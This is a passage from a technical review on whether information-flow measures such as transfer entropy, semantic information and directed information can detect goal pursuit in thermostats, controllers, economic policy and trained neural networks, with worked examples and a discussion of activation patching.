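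4. Try partial scramblings, which stop the system from distinguishing some states of the environment. Find the one that removes the most information without changing V. The information that remains is the semantic information.

The method can use different measures of information. Stored semantic information uses the mutual information between system and environment at the start. Observed semantic information uses transfer entropy, and so covers what the system learns along the way:

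Observed semantic information = min Σₜ I(Yₜ; Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ),

where the minimum is over the partial scramblings that leave V unchanged.

In their worked example, food lies in one of five places in a row. An agent starts in the middle, knows where the food is, and can eat it from one place away. Its knowledge is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. But the agent can eat at once if the food is in any of the three central places, so it does not need to tell these apart, and its semantic information is only 1.37 bits. The value of the information over five time steps is 22.1 bits, because an agent that does not find food falls into a disordered "death" state.

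Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a large amount of semantic information. A rock has very little, because moving it to another field would not affect how long it lasts. A bird that remembers where it hid its food would probably die if someone moved it to a different forest, so its memories have a high value. Unlike the earlier measures, which need only records, this one requires intervention or a model good enough to predict what scrambling would do.

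A thermostat's semantic information depends on what counts as the system. The device lasts just as long whether or not its state is correlated with the temperature, so on its own it has almost no semantic information. If the system also includes the air in the house, and the environment is the weather, the information becomes valuable. Suppose regulation keeps the indoor temperature at one of two equally likely values, and scrambling the information would spread the temperature evenly over eight. The entropy would then rise from 1 bit to 3, so the value of the information is 2 bits.

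The choice of viability function matters too. A thermostat wired in reverse can push the temperature to one extreme and hold it there. The temperature's entropy is then low, so the house could score as well as one with a working thermostat. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention an alternative, the probability that the system stays within a specified set of viable states. If that set is 18 to 22 degrees, the reversed thermostat's information has a negative value, but the investigator has then supplied the goal. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function, but argue that, unlike a utility function, it can apply to any physical system. They also argue that it might eventually be derived from the system's own dynamics.

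### Three classes of information processing

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Brett Kagan and colleagues sort systems into three classes by how their outputs depend on their inputs. They argue that only systems in the highest class could be agents.

- **Class I** systems have no memory, and only scale their input: output(t) = α(t) × input(t) + ε(t). The gain, α, may change over time but does not depend on the input, and ε is random error.
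- **Class II** systems apply a fixed transformation, T, which may filter the input, compare it with a threshold, or draw on a memory of past inputs: output(t) = T[input(t)] + ε(t).
- **Class III** systems have a transformation that changes with their own outputs: output(t) = Tₜ[input(t)] + ε(t), where Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, output(t)) and G is the rule for updating it.

The paper lists "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" in Class II, although bang-bang control is another name for switching fully on or off. By the paper's own formulas, both belong in Class II. An on/off thermostat gives the same output at 10 degrees as at 15, so the temperature cannot be recovered from the output, whereas in Class I it could be, apart from the error. The thermostat in the paper's simulation does fit Class I, but only because a preset timetable changes its gain regardless of the input,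 while a real thermostat has to respond to the temperature.

The line between Class II and Class III also depends on how an investigator describes the system. Kagan and colleagues' example of Class II is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to it. They treat a change in its resistance as a change of internal state under a fixed rule. Their Class III example is a memristor that also adjusts its own sensitivity to recent activity. This adjustment follows fixed equations too, so an investigator could call the sensitivity another internal state and put the device in Class II.

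A system can belong to Class III without being an agent. The adaptive memristor, for example, adjusts itself without learning or pursuing anything. A thermostat that retuned itself after each heating cycle would also be in Class III, even if the retuning made it worse at controlling temperature.

### Who draws the boundary of the agent?

All these calculations require first deciding where the agent ends and its surroundings begin. In the model, the loose wire runs from the sensor to the switch. If the wire belongs to the thermostat, the observation is the reading that enters the wire, and the thermostat has an empowerment of 0.358 bits and a plasticity of 0.105 bits. If the wire belongs to the room, the observation is the signal that comes out of the wire. The thermostat then follows that signal exactly, so its empowerment falls to zero and its plasticity rises to 0.827 bits. Under the two-flow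 criterion, the thermostat is therefore an agent only if the wire is counted as part of it.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that agency always depends on choices made by the observer. They start from an account by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), which they divide into four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. Each condition, they argue, requires a prior choice. For a learning program, the boundary might enclose a whole neural network or only its last few layers. Any behaviour also fits some goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal.

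Kagan and colleagues reject this view because it makes agency a property of the observer's perspective instead of the system. Yet their classification also requires someone to decide what counts as the input, the output, the internal state and the rule. Abel and colleagues do not formally prove that agency depends on the frame, and they leave open how to choose a good one. Some frames may be much more useful than others for predicting what a system will do.

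Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to define its own individuality. According to *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023), they link individuality closely to autonomy, in which a system's parts form an irreducible, interrelated network. A living cell, which builds its own membrane, is a natural candidate, but a thermostat is not, because its manufacturer decided which parts belong to it.

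Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, takes the opposite position, that observers create agents by choosing what to include in the system they observe. One example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that operates a small door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules pass only from right to left. An observer who watches only the gas sees it gather on the left from any starting arrangement, so shrinking appears to be its goal. If the observer includes the demon and its memory, the total entropy stays constant and the apparent goal disappears.

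Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose choosing the boundary by calculating semantic information for many ways of dividing the world and many lengths of time, then selecting the divisions and lengths of time with the most. For a heated house, the boundary would probably go around the building rather than the thermostat. They leave open which of their measures to maximise, and the chosen boundary would still depend on the viability function.

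Biehl points out that measures such as empowerment and autonomy usually assume that the same variables represent the agent at every moment and in every possible history. This assumption suits a thermostat fixed to a wall, but not an organism that moves, replaces its material and eventually dies. Biehl illustrates the problem with gliders in cellular automata, which occupy different cells as they move and don't appear at all in some histories. Biehl therefore looks for patterns across space and time in which every part makes the other parts more probable, and defines actions and perceptions for them. Such a pattern isn't necessarily an agent, since a soap bubble can be one too. Biehl also requires an agent to pursue goals, but the thesis doesn't define goal pursuit.

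## Does pursuing a goal leave a detectable information flow?

If a system corrects for events it cannot predict, information about those events must flow into its actions, and several theorems give the minimum amount. But a system that makes matters worse can have the same flow. The flow from actions to outcome may not show up in the recorded data, even when only the actions keep the outcome steady.

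### How much information control requires

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on what feedback can add to control. They measure control by how much it reduces the uncertainty about a system's state, because holding a system near a chosen state requires at least that. Let X be the state before the controller acts, X′ the state afterwards, and C the action that the controller chooses. Then

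H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C),

where ΔH_open is the largest reduction in entropy that the controller could achieve by acting blindly. Each bit of information about the state therefore allows at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can either press a button that toggles it or leave it alone. If the controller acts without sensing the lamp, the lamp is still equally likely to be on or off afterwards. A controller that senses the lamp can make sure it ends up off, removing 1 bit of entropy with 1 bit of information. If its sensor is wrong 10 per cent of the time, it has 0.531 bits of information and can remove only 0.531 bits of entropy. If the lamp had a separate off switch, the controller could turn it off without any information about its state.

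The proof starts from the fact that, for any given value of C, the controller takes one fixed action. It can therefore do no better than a blind controller, so H(X|C) − H(X′|C) ≤ ΔH_open. Adding I(X;C), which equals H(X) − H(X|C), to both sides gives H(X) − H(X′|C) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C). Knowing C cannot increase the average uncertainty about X′, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C), and the limit follows. Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, adds that ΔH_open must be the maximum over all starting distributions, because observing the system changes the distribution on which the controller acts.

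This limit applies to a single action. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) describes the multi-step version as very weak, because it guarantees only that some strategy obeys it. That version counts the information each action shares with the current state but leaves out earlier measurements, which directed information includes.

A controller needs a continuing supply of information to keep an unstable system near its target. Suppose a deviation from the target doubles every second unless the controller corrects it. Uncertainty about the deviation doubles too, so the controller must halve its uncertainty every second, which takes 1 bit. If the deviation grows by a factor a at each step, the minimum is log₂|a| bits per step, and a system with several unstable directions needs the sum of their minimums. Tanaka, Mohajerin Esfahani and Mitter (2015) note in *LQG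 Control with Minimum Directed Information* that researchers including Nair and Evans found the same minimum using different definitions of the data rate.

Touchette and Lloyd found a similar minimum for a chaotic system, in which small differences grow on average by a factor of 2^λ per step. If every available action leaves the system chaotic, the controller needs at least as many bits per step as the smallest λ among those actions. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions a related limit in biology, where the number of signalling events in a cell restricts how closely the cell can control its number of molecules.

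Tanaka and colleagues asked how little directed information from state to action a controller needs to reach a required standard of performance. They studied linear systems with Gaussian disturbances and a cost that depends on the squares of the deviations and the actions. The best controller combines a sensor with noise deliberately added to remove detail the task does not require, a filter that estimates the state from all the readings so far, and a rule that chooses actions as if the estimate were correct.

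For a single variable, the minimum is easy to calculate if actions cost nothing. Suppose each step multiplies the deviation by a and adds a random disturbance with variance 1, and the controller must keep the variance of the deviation at V. After each reading, the remaining uncertainty has some variance q. The controller cancels the part of the deviation that it has estimated, and the rest grows to a²q + 1 by the next step, so V = a²q + 1. Each reading must therefore reduce the variance from V to (V − 1)/a², which takes

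½ log₂ [ a²V / (V − 1) ] bits.

| Variance V of the deviation | Deviation doubles at each step (a = 2) | Deviation neither grows nor shrinks (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.73 bits | 1.73 bits |
| 2 | 1.50 bits | 0.50 bits |
| 5 | 1.16 bits | 0.16 bits |
| Any finite value | more than 1 bit | more than 0 bits |

Tanaka and colleagues report that these minimums are also lower bounds on the average number of bits per step that a digital link from sensor to controller needs. They also report that, for a single variable, a suitable code needs at most about 1.75 bits more than the minimum.

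All these limits concern the flow from state to action, which Abel and colleagues call plasticity. They do not determine how much information an observer will find flowing from action to state. They also allow some outcomes to stay steady with no information. If a is less than 1, deviations die away on their own, as when a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl.

### A theorem about successful regulation

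LuValle and colleagues derived a minimum for every link between a challenge and the response to it. Their theorem measures success at a task instead of entropy, and makes these assumptions:

- The challenge, W, is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the background conditions, K.
- The challenge affects a sensor or memory state M, which affects an action Q, which affects an external response R. All four have two possible values.
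- No other causal path leads from the challenge to the response.
- Given K, the errors in the three links are independent of one another, and no unrecorded common driver affects neighbouring variables in the chain.
- Success means that R equals W, and no response chosen without regard to the challenge succeeds more than half the time.

If the error rate ε is below one half, I(W;M|K), I(M;Q|K) and I(Q;R|K) are each at least 1 − h(ε) bits, where h(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. These quantities equal interventional flows if the experimenter sets each variable to each of its values as often as that value occurs during the task.

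Anyone who sees the response can guess the challenge with an error rate of ε, so the response must contain at least 1 − h(ε) bits about the challenge. That information must have passed through every link in the chain from challenge to response. For example, if a regulator succeeds 78.8 per cent of the time, each link must carry at least 0.255 bits.

Without these assumptions, success may not require information. A heater on a timer can cope with a predictable cold night, and thick insulation can protect a house without sensing anything. LuValle and colleagues note that their theorem does not rule out living things that survive by dormancy or passive protection. Finding no measured flow is therefore evidence against goal pursuit only where the challenge is unpredictable and requires different responses.

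### The same information with opposite results

LuValle and colleagues simulated two controllers for this task to show that having the required information is not enough for success. The sensor and actuator were each wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the internal link 5 per cent. One controller tried to match the challenge, and the other inverted the action. Reversing a binary signal loses no information, so both controllers had 0.531 bits in each of the sensor and actuator links and 0.714 in the internal link.

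The first controller succeeded with probability 0.788 and the second with probability 0.212. Simulations of 100,000 challenges for each controller gave the same figures to four decimal places. A third controller, which ignored the challenge and acted at random, succeeded half the time. As the links became more reliable, the first controller succeeded more often and the second less often, reaching 100 per cent and zero when there were no errors.

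The flows through the sensor and the actuator were also equal, so successful regulation does not require more information to leave a system than enters it. LuValle and colleagues conclude that an investigator must specify the requirement separately and then test whether the system meets it. For living things, they suggest comparing survival when a channel is intact with survival when it is disrupted, while checking that the disruption does no other damage.

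Entropy reduction also doesn't show whether a controller serves a given goal. A controller that presses the lamp's button whenever the lamp is on always leaves it off, while one that presses the button whenever the lamp is off always leaves it on. Both use 1 bit of information to remove 1 bit of entropy, but if the goal is to save electricity, only the first controller helps.

### How control can hide its own effect

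In Kennaway's simulation, the controller's output was almost uncorrelated with the variable it controlled, but almost perfectly correlated with a disturbance it did not sense. Control was good but not perfect, since the disturbance varied about 23 times as much as the remaining error.

Kennaway presents this as a failure of faithfulness, an assumption behind many methods for inferring causes from data. Faithfulness means that causally connected variables are also statistically dependent, unless the pattern of causes alone guarantees independence. Its defenders say exceptions are improbable because separate influences would have to cancel exactly by coincidence. Kennaway replies that controllers work by cancelling disturbances. The near-zero correlations persist when the controller's settings change slightly or more data is collected.

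Correlation can miss dependences that transfer entropy would find, but a small change to the example makes transfer entropy fail too. Let the disturbance D be a random walk, which goes up or down by 1 at each step with equal probability. The controlled variable is P = O + D, where O is the controller's output, and the target is zero. After each step the controller subtracts the deviation from its output:

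Oₜ₊₁ = Oₜ − Pₜ.

The table shows the first five steps of one possible run.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance, D | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Output, O | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Controlled variable, P | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Replacing Pₜ by Oₜ + Dₜ in the controller's rule gives Oₜ₊₁ = −Dₜ. The output always cancels the disturbance from one step earlier, so P is just the latest change in D:

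Pₜ = Dₜ − Dₜ₋₁.

P is therefore a series of fair coin tosses worth +1 or −1. Nothing earlier helps to predict the next toss, so the transfer entropy from O to P is zero. The directed information from O to P also includes the present output, but it is zero too because the controller sets that output before the toss. O's own past leaves two equally likely values for the next output, and P shows which one will occur, so the transfer entropy from P to O is 1 bit per step.

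The measures thus indicate that P drives O and that O has no effect on P. But if the controller stopped, P would follow the random walk and typically be about 100 units from zero after 10,000 steps. The controller is also as efficient as Touchette and Lloyd's limit allows. Just before each correction, P is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The correction brings P to zero, using 1 bit of information to remove 1 bit of entropy, and the next step of the disturbance adds a new bit of entropy.

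No other statistic calculated from O and P would do better. Suppose P really is a series of coin tosses and O is a running total from which a clerk subtracts each result. The clerk has no effect on the tosses, but the two records have exactly the same statistics as the controller's.

### Why the theorem still holds

The zero from O to P does not contradict the theorem of LuValle and colleagues, which requires information in every link, because their task differs in two ways. Their challenge reaches the outcome only through the action, whereas here the disturbance also acts on P directly. Success in their task also requires the response to match the challenge, which makes the two dependent, while a controller succeeds by keeping P from depending on past disturbances.

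The theorem does apply if the "response" is the controller's correction instead of P. Each change in D appears in P, and O then changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. No direct path to this correction bypasses the controller, and each link carries 1 bit.

O's influence on P is also real, but only intervention reveals it. The theorem excludes direct paths and common drivers, so observed and interventional information are equal there. In the random-walk example, earlier values of D affect both O and P, and the observed information from O to P is zero even though the interventional flow is not.

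### When the influence becomes visible

Derpich and colleagues proved that the directed information from action to outcome cannot exceed the information that the outcome shares with randomness entering the rest of the loop (here the sensor, the set value and the controller). If these add no randomness, the directed information is zero, however well or badly the controller works.

For example, suppose the controller corrects only half of each deviation. P then varies more, but Pₜ₊₁ equals half of Pₜ plus a coin toss, so O adds no information about Pₜ₊₁ beyond what P's own past provides. A controller wired in reverse, which adds the deviation instead of subtracting it, also has zero flow from O to P and 1 bit from P to O, the same as the working controller, but after ten steps P is typically hundreds of units from its target.

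Random actions can reveal the influence, as the loose wire did for the thermostat. Let the controller add a random term, E, to its output:

Oₜ₊₁ = Oₜ − Pₜ + Eₜ₊₁.

If E is +1 or −1 with equal probability, P becomes the sum of two coin tosses, which can be 2, 0 or −2 and has an entropy of 1.5 bits. An observer who knows the present output can work out E, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about P, so the directed information from O to P is 0.5 bits per step. Transfer entropy is still zero, because it excludes the present output, and earlier outputs contain no information about the new value of E. If E instead changes sign only 10 per cent of the time, earlier outputs help predict P, and transfer entropy detects a weak influence.

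| Controller | Mean square of P | Directed information, O to P | Transfer entropy, O to P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the whole deviation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrects half the deviation | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Wired in reverse | Grows without limit | 0 | 0 |
| Adds a new random term at each step | 2 | 0.5 bits | 0 |
| Adds a random term that persists | 2 | 0.31 bits | 0.07 bits |

The random term could come from a faulty sensor, an unsteady actuator or deliberate experimentation. It could also be a set value that moves between +1 and −1, since the equation is the same. A positive flow therefore does not show whether a system is pursuing a changing goal accurately or a fixed goal clumsily. Similarly, in Kennaway's simulation, the correlation between output and perception rose to 0.718 when the reference varied as much as the disturbance.

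A record of the disturbance can also help, because an observer could then see that P always equals O + D. Late in a long run, conditioning on only the present value of D gives nearly 1 bit of information between O and P, but conditioning on the last two values of D gives zero, because those two values already determine P. Following the usual advice to include enough history of a common driver would therefore hide the influence again.

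The record would also have to be very accurate. In another of Kennaway's simulations, the recorded disturbances made up 90 per cent of the total variance. The sum of output and disturbance would have equalled P exactly if the record had been complete, but its correlation with P was only 0.132 because the unrecorded part varied much more than P did.

### Interventions on a controlled system

Intervention shows the influence directly. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin at some step and adds 10 to O if it lands heads. P is then 9 or 11 after heads and −1 or 1 after tails, so the toss can be worked out from P and the interventional flow is 1 bit. By the next step, the controller has removed the whole shift, so P no longer contains any information about the toss and a measurement taken then would miss the effect.

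Holding O fixed for longer stops the controller from working, and P begins to wander. Disturbing P while the controller is working gives different information. This is how Kennaway's test for hidden controllers works, which William Powers called the Test for the Controlled Variable:

1. Choose a variable that may be under control, and a disturbance that should affect it through a known physical route.
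2. Apply the disturbance and see whether the variable moves much less than expected.
3. If it does, look for something else that changes so as to oppose the disturbance. This may be the controller's output.
4. Investigate what the controller senses, what set value it uses and how it produces its output.

In the random-walk example, an experimenter could add 10 to D and keep it there. P would jump for one step and then return to +1 or −1, while O would shift by −10. The reversed controller would fail this test, because P would move further from zero. The test can therefore distinguish two systems with identical transfer entropies.

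The disturbance must be small and slow enough for the controller to counter. Passive systems can also resist a push, but Kennaway notes that a ball in a bowl stays displaced for as long as a constant force acts on it, whereas the controller in the main simulation brings its variable all the way back. That difference is not conclusive, because some controllers leave a small permanent error. The later steps may also be hard. Showing that mammals control their deep body temperature is easy, but finding the mechanism that senses it is harder.

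### Money and economic output

Economists met the same problem when they used Granger causality to judge whether government policy works. Buiter (1984), in *Granger-Causality and Stabilization Policy*, gave examples in which the money supply helps stabilise economic output but does not Granger-cause it, either in mean or in variance. Other researchers had already shown that money can Granger-cause output even when changing the policy rule would have no effect.

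Buiter (1986), in *Granger-Causality and Policy Ineffectiveness*, reduced the argument to two equations. Let Y be the target, such as output, and x the policy instrument:

Yₜ = A·Yₜ₋₁ + C·xₜ + uₜ

xₜ = G·Yₜ₋₁ + eₜ.

A describes how long changes in the target last, C is the effect of the instrument and G is the government's rule. The terms u and e are new random errors in each period. Substituting the rule into the equation for the target gives

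Yₜ = (A + CG)·Yₜ₋₁ + C·eₜ + uₜ.

Past values of x no longer appear in the equation, so they cannot improve a forecast that already uses the past of Y. The rule can still greatly reduce the target's variance. If A is 0.9, C is 1, u has variance 1 and the government makes no errors, setting G to −0.9 reduces the variance to 1, from 5.26 without any policy. The random-walk controller is the case where A = C = 1 and G = −1, with x as the change in O from one step to the next.

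Granger accepted the examples but called the framework "academic, sterile and quite unrealistic", objecting that governments in practice control their instruments imperfectly, use different information from the public and lack accurate models of the economy. Buiter added imperfect control, extra information and uncertain objectives to the equations, and past values of x still did not improve prediction. Buiter conceded that a test might give a positive result if investigators left out information the government had used. This would be the familiar error of omitting a common driver, not evidence that policy works.

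Buiter's further claim that the result holds whatever the delay between a policy and its effect is not quite right when policy is subject to random errors. If the instrument takes one period longer to act, last period's error affects the target now, so past values of x improve the forecast. Granger's point about imperfect control therefore matters in that case, but the test is still unreliable in general, because it would not detect the influence of a government that followed its rule exactly.

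### A defence based on time scale

Kennaway concludes that no causal analysis method that relies on faithfulness can work on control systems. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, agrees that failures of faithfulness are widespread and that the usual defence of faithfulness does not cover them, but argues that they need not prevent causal inference.

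Weinberger's example is the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, spinning balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. A brief change in the engine's load alters its speed, the position of the balls and the supply of steam, but the speed long afterwards is independent of that change, even though a chain of causes connects the two. This independence does not rely on two causal paths cancelling by coincidence, so the argument that exact cancellation is improbable does not apply.

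Weinberger's solution is to use different causal models for different time scales. A model of the engine's second-by-second behaviour should include the effect of a brief change in load, while a model of its settled behaviour should leave it out. Likewise, turning on an oven in a room with a thermostat affects the temperature for a while but is not a cause of the long-run temperature. On this view, controllers even make causal inference easier, because they stop small disturbances from affecting everything else later.

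This works well for finding what has lasting effects, but less well for finding the controller. In the random-walk example, the flow from O to P is zero even though the observer records every step at the controller's own speed. Kennaway also simulated disturbances that changed ten times faster than the controller could respond. The system never settled, yet the correlation between output and perception remained zero.

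Weinberger considers failures that come from deterministic relationships the least worrying, because an investigator will probably notice them. An observer of the random walk would notice that each output equals the previous output minus the previous value of P. But the clerk's running total follows the same rule, so noticing the rule does not show whether O has any effect on P.

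## Can they find a goal-directed part inside a trained network?

Developers can record every unit of a trained network without noise, repeat any run exactly, and intervene however they like. These conditions are much better than those neuroscientists have. Even so, transfer entropy is poorly suited to networks, and the methods that come closest to finding a goal all use intervention.

### Layers, tokens, recurrent steps and training steps

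A neural network is a set of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit calculates a number, its activation, from the activations it receives, using weights adjusted during training. In a feed-forward network, the input passes through the layers once, from first to last. Investigators can treat the layers as time steps, but each unit has only one value per pass, so they have to estimate the statistics from many passes with different inputs.

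A single pass through the network contains no feedback loop, because no layer sends anything back to an earlier one. Feedback can occur if the network reads text it has generated, carries an internal state from one step to the next, or goes through further training.

Most language models are transformers, which produce one token (a word or part of a word) per pass and add it to the input for the next. Their attention heads, units that bring in information from earlier tokens, have a new value for each token. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, point out that time can be defined in several ways in a transformer, and treat each generated token as one time step. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same time step, with a delay of one token.

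This time step is too coarse to capture much of the influence between heads. An early head can affect a later one within a single pass, and transfer entropy leaves out influence within a step. A late head can affect an early one only through the token that it helps to choose. If the network reads a fixed text instead of writing its own, the late head can't affect the early one at all. Its activation may still predict the early head's next one because it helps to predict the next word of the text, and an investigator could easily mistake this for feedback.

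A recurrent network updates its internal state at every step, so its steps are a more natural choice of time axis, though training steps can also be used. *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking* (2025) calculates transfer entropy over successive training sweeps of a small model to detect grokking, where a model starts to do well on new data long after it has fitted its training data. Statistics change during training, so this approach risks the same kind of false positives that drift produced between learning agents that had never interacted.

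### Determinism

Most networks are deterministic, so the same input always gives the same activations. In a language model, the text so far determines every activation, and chance enters only when the program picks the next token from the model's probabilities. Because the text drives all the units, it can make one unit appear to influence another when it doesn't. Conditioning on the text would remove these false influences, but it would also remove the real ones, because no uncertainty about the activations remains once the text and the network are known.

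Continuous values cause a different problem. Bian and Bollt (2025), in *The problem of infinite information flow*, consider a target whose next value is an exact function of its own present value and the source's. The transfer entropy is infinite if the target's present value alone leaves a continuous range of possible next values, and zero if the source has no effect. In this case, transfer entropy can show whether the source influences the target but not how strongly.

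One rule adds the source and target and keeps the fractional part. Another multiplies the sum by 100 before keeping the fractional part. The transfer entropy is infinite for both, even though knowing both inputs to within 0.01 narrows the first rule's result to within 0.02 and gives no information about the second's.

Investigators get finite values by sorting activations into bins, but the number of bins affects the result. Suppose a unit multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by 2 and keeps the fractional part. By Bian and Bollt's formula, the input gives 7.2 bits about the output with 300 bins and 10.6 bits with 3,000. If the unit multiplies by 10 instead, the values are 4.9 and 8.2 bits. The first unit scores higher with either number of bins, but the sizes mean little. Adding noise is no better, since in Bian and Bollt's example the result depends only on the amount of noise.

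The same problem had already affected research on how networks learn. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that earlier studies plotted binned estimates of the mutual information between a network's input and its layers. In a deterministic network with smooth, steadily rising activation functions, the true mutual information is either infinite or a constant that does not depend on the weights.

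### Copies, units and fixed goals

Networks often hold the same information in several places. Suppose units A and B always show the same random bit, and unit C copies A one step later, with no input from B. The transfer entropy to C is 1 bit from A and 1 bit from B. Conditioning on the other unit reduces both to zero. Neither calculation shows that C copies A rather than B, but changing B alone would show this because C would not be affected.

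Transformers make such confusion likely because their attention heads read from and write to a shared channel called the residual stream. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) found strong correlations between heads in the same layer, which cannot affect one another within a forward pass. They attribute the correlations to the heads' shared input and try to reduce them by adjusting for the overall size of the stream.

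The investigator also has to choose which units to analyze. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that neurons, heads and layers do not cleanly match the functional parts of a network. A head's output is a long list of numbers, which Li and colleagues reduce to its overall magnitude, as do Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues. If a head writes one of two opposite vectors of equal length, its output can carry one bit of information even though its magnitude never changes.

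Directed information and transfer entropy can miss a goal that stays constant. A thermostat's set value determines what it does, but if nobody touches the dial, the set value has no entropy and can transfer no information. A network's weights are normally also constant while it is in use. If they encode a fixed goal, the measures will detect no information flow from that goal until someone changes it.

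### Evolved brains with known wiring

The closest test with known wiring used much simpler networks. In *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2020) evolved artificial brains of 16 binary neurons connected by two-input, one-output logic gates. Some populations evolved to detect whether an object was moving and in which direction, using two sensors. Others evolved to identify which of five directions a sound came from, using the difference in its arrival time at two ears. After 10,000 generations, 98 of 100 populations had produced a perfect motion detector and 71 of 100 a perfect sound locator.

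The researchers recorded every neuron in each perfect brain during every possible trial, then calculated transfer entropy between every pair of neurons, using one step of history. They counted any value above zero as a link and compared these links with the brain's true direct influences, which they worked out from its wiring and logic.

| | Motion detection | Sound localisation |
|---|---|---|
| True links detected | 73.1% | 78.7% |
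| Absent links reported as present | 7.7% | 18.5% |
| Correct links per brain | 6.8 | 10.1 |
| False links per brain | 19.0 | 45.1 |

False links outnumbered correct ones in both tasks because most pairs of neurons have no link. About 26 per cent of the reported links were real in the motion detectors, and about 18 per cent in the sound locators. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has 144 attention heads and so 20,592 ordered pairs of heads. An error rate of 7.7 per cent across those pairs would produce about 1,600 false links.

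Tehrani-Saleh and Adami attribute the difference between the tasks to the logic that evolved. Neither input to an exclusive-or gate alone gives any information about its output, as with the staircase lamp, so transfer entropy misses the whole bit. For an AND gate, it misses part of the information. The output has 0.81 bits of entropy, but the transfer entropies from the two inputs add up to only 0.62. Using such figures for every gate the task required, they estimated an average error of 0.25 bits per gate in the motion detectors and 0.34 in the sound locators. The sound locators also needed more gates, about seven compared with five.

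This accounts for missed links and for flows that look too small. It does not explain why the sound locators had so many more false links, along with a slightly higher detection rate. The false links come from chance regularities in the brains' activity, such as repeating signals. The main reason for the gap may be that the sound task had only five different trials, compared with 16 for motion, which gave its neurons fewer opportunities to behave differently from one another. Longer recordings would not help, because a deterministic brain behaves exactly the same way each time a trial is repeated.

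The researchers removed gates one at a time and found that about a third were unnecessary for detecting motion. Even a perfect wiring map would not have shown which gates mattered for the task.

### Recent work on trained networks

Since 2025, researchers have used these and related measures for other purposes. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) uses mutual information during training to encourage groups of units in a recurrent network to specialise. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (2026) calculates transfer entropy in a neural cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all follow the same learned rule. For each cell, it finds the direction in which more information leaves than enters. Self-maintenance resembles goal pursuit, but the automaton has no separate controller to find because every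 cell follows the same rule.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues studied language models using a method that extends partial information decomposition over time. They recorded the activity of each attention head while a model generated 100-token answers, measured the synergy and redundancy between every pair of heads, and ranked the heads from most synergistic to most redundant. The most synergistic heads were in the middle layers, a pattern that was absent in untrained networks and appeared gradually during training.

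They then switched off heads in order of synergy, which changed the models' output more than switching them off at random. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads also reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding it to random heads or to the most redundant ones. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), a review, concludes that the synergistic core is "causally necessary" for capabilities that demand integration. However, the synergy ranking closely follows depth, and the random heads came from the whole network. A comparison with random heads from the same layers would show whether synergy matters or whether middle layers are just more important. In either case, a part can be important for many tasks without pursuing a goal.

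None of these studies tried to locate a goal-directed part, and none did. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) does propose a way to detect mesa-optimisers, which are parts of a trained system that pursue objectives of their own. It would measure how closely their behaviour matches that of an ideal agent driven by curiosity and empowerment. The proposal is theoretical and its assumptions are doubtful, because a part with a narrow goal, such as keeping one number constant, might do little to seek novelty or keep many options open.

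### Replacing activations

Activation patching uses the access that a network allows. To find which part of a language model keeps track of a name, a researcher would:

1. Run the model on a sentence and store all its activations.
2. Run it on a similar sentence with a different name.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace one activation with its stored value from the first.
4. See whether the model's answer changes to the name in the first sentence.

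Researchers can test whether an activation affects a network's answer by changing the activation and seeing whether the answer changes. Ablation is a related method that removes a component's contribution. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that setting activations to zero can disrupt the network in ways that never occur naturally. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses average values instead, and writes the procedure as an intervention in Pearl's notation. It tests a proposed circuit by checking that the network still works when everything outside the circuit is set to its average value, and that the network fails when the circuit itself is set to its average values.

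Patching can also test ideas about goals. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes causal abstraction, in which researchers propose a simple causal model of the network and check whether patching has the effects the model predicts. Suppose a network steers a mouse through a maze, and one group of units seems to store the mouse's destination. Replacing their activations with those from a run with another destination should send the mouse there without changing how it avoids walls. That result would be good evidence that these units represent a target, though other parts of the network may do the steering.

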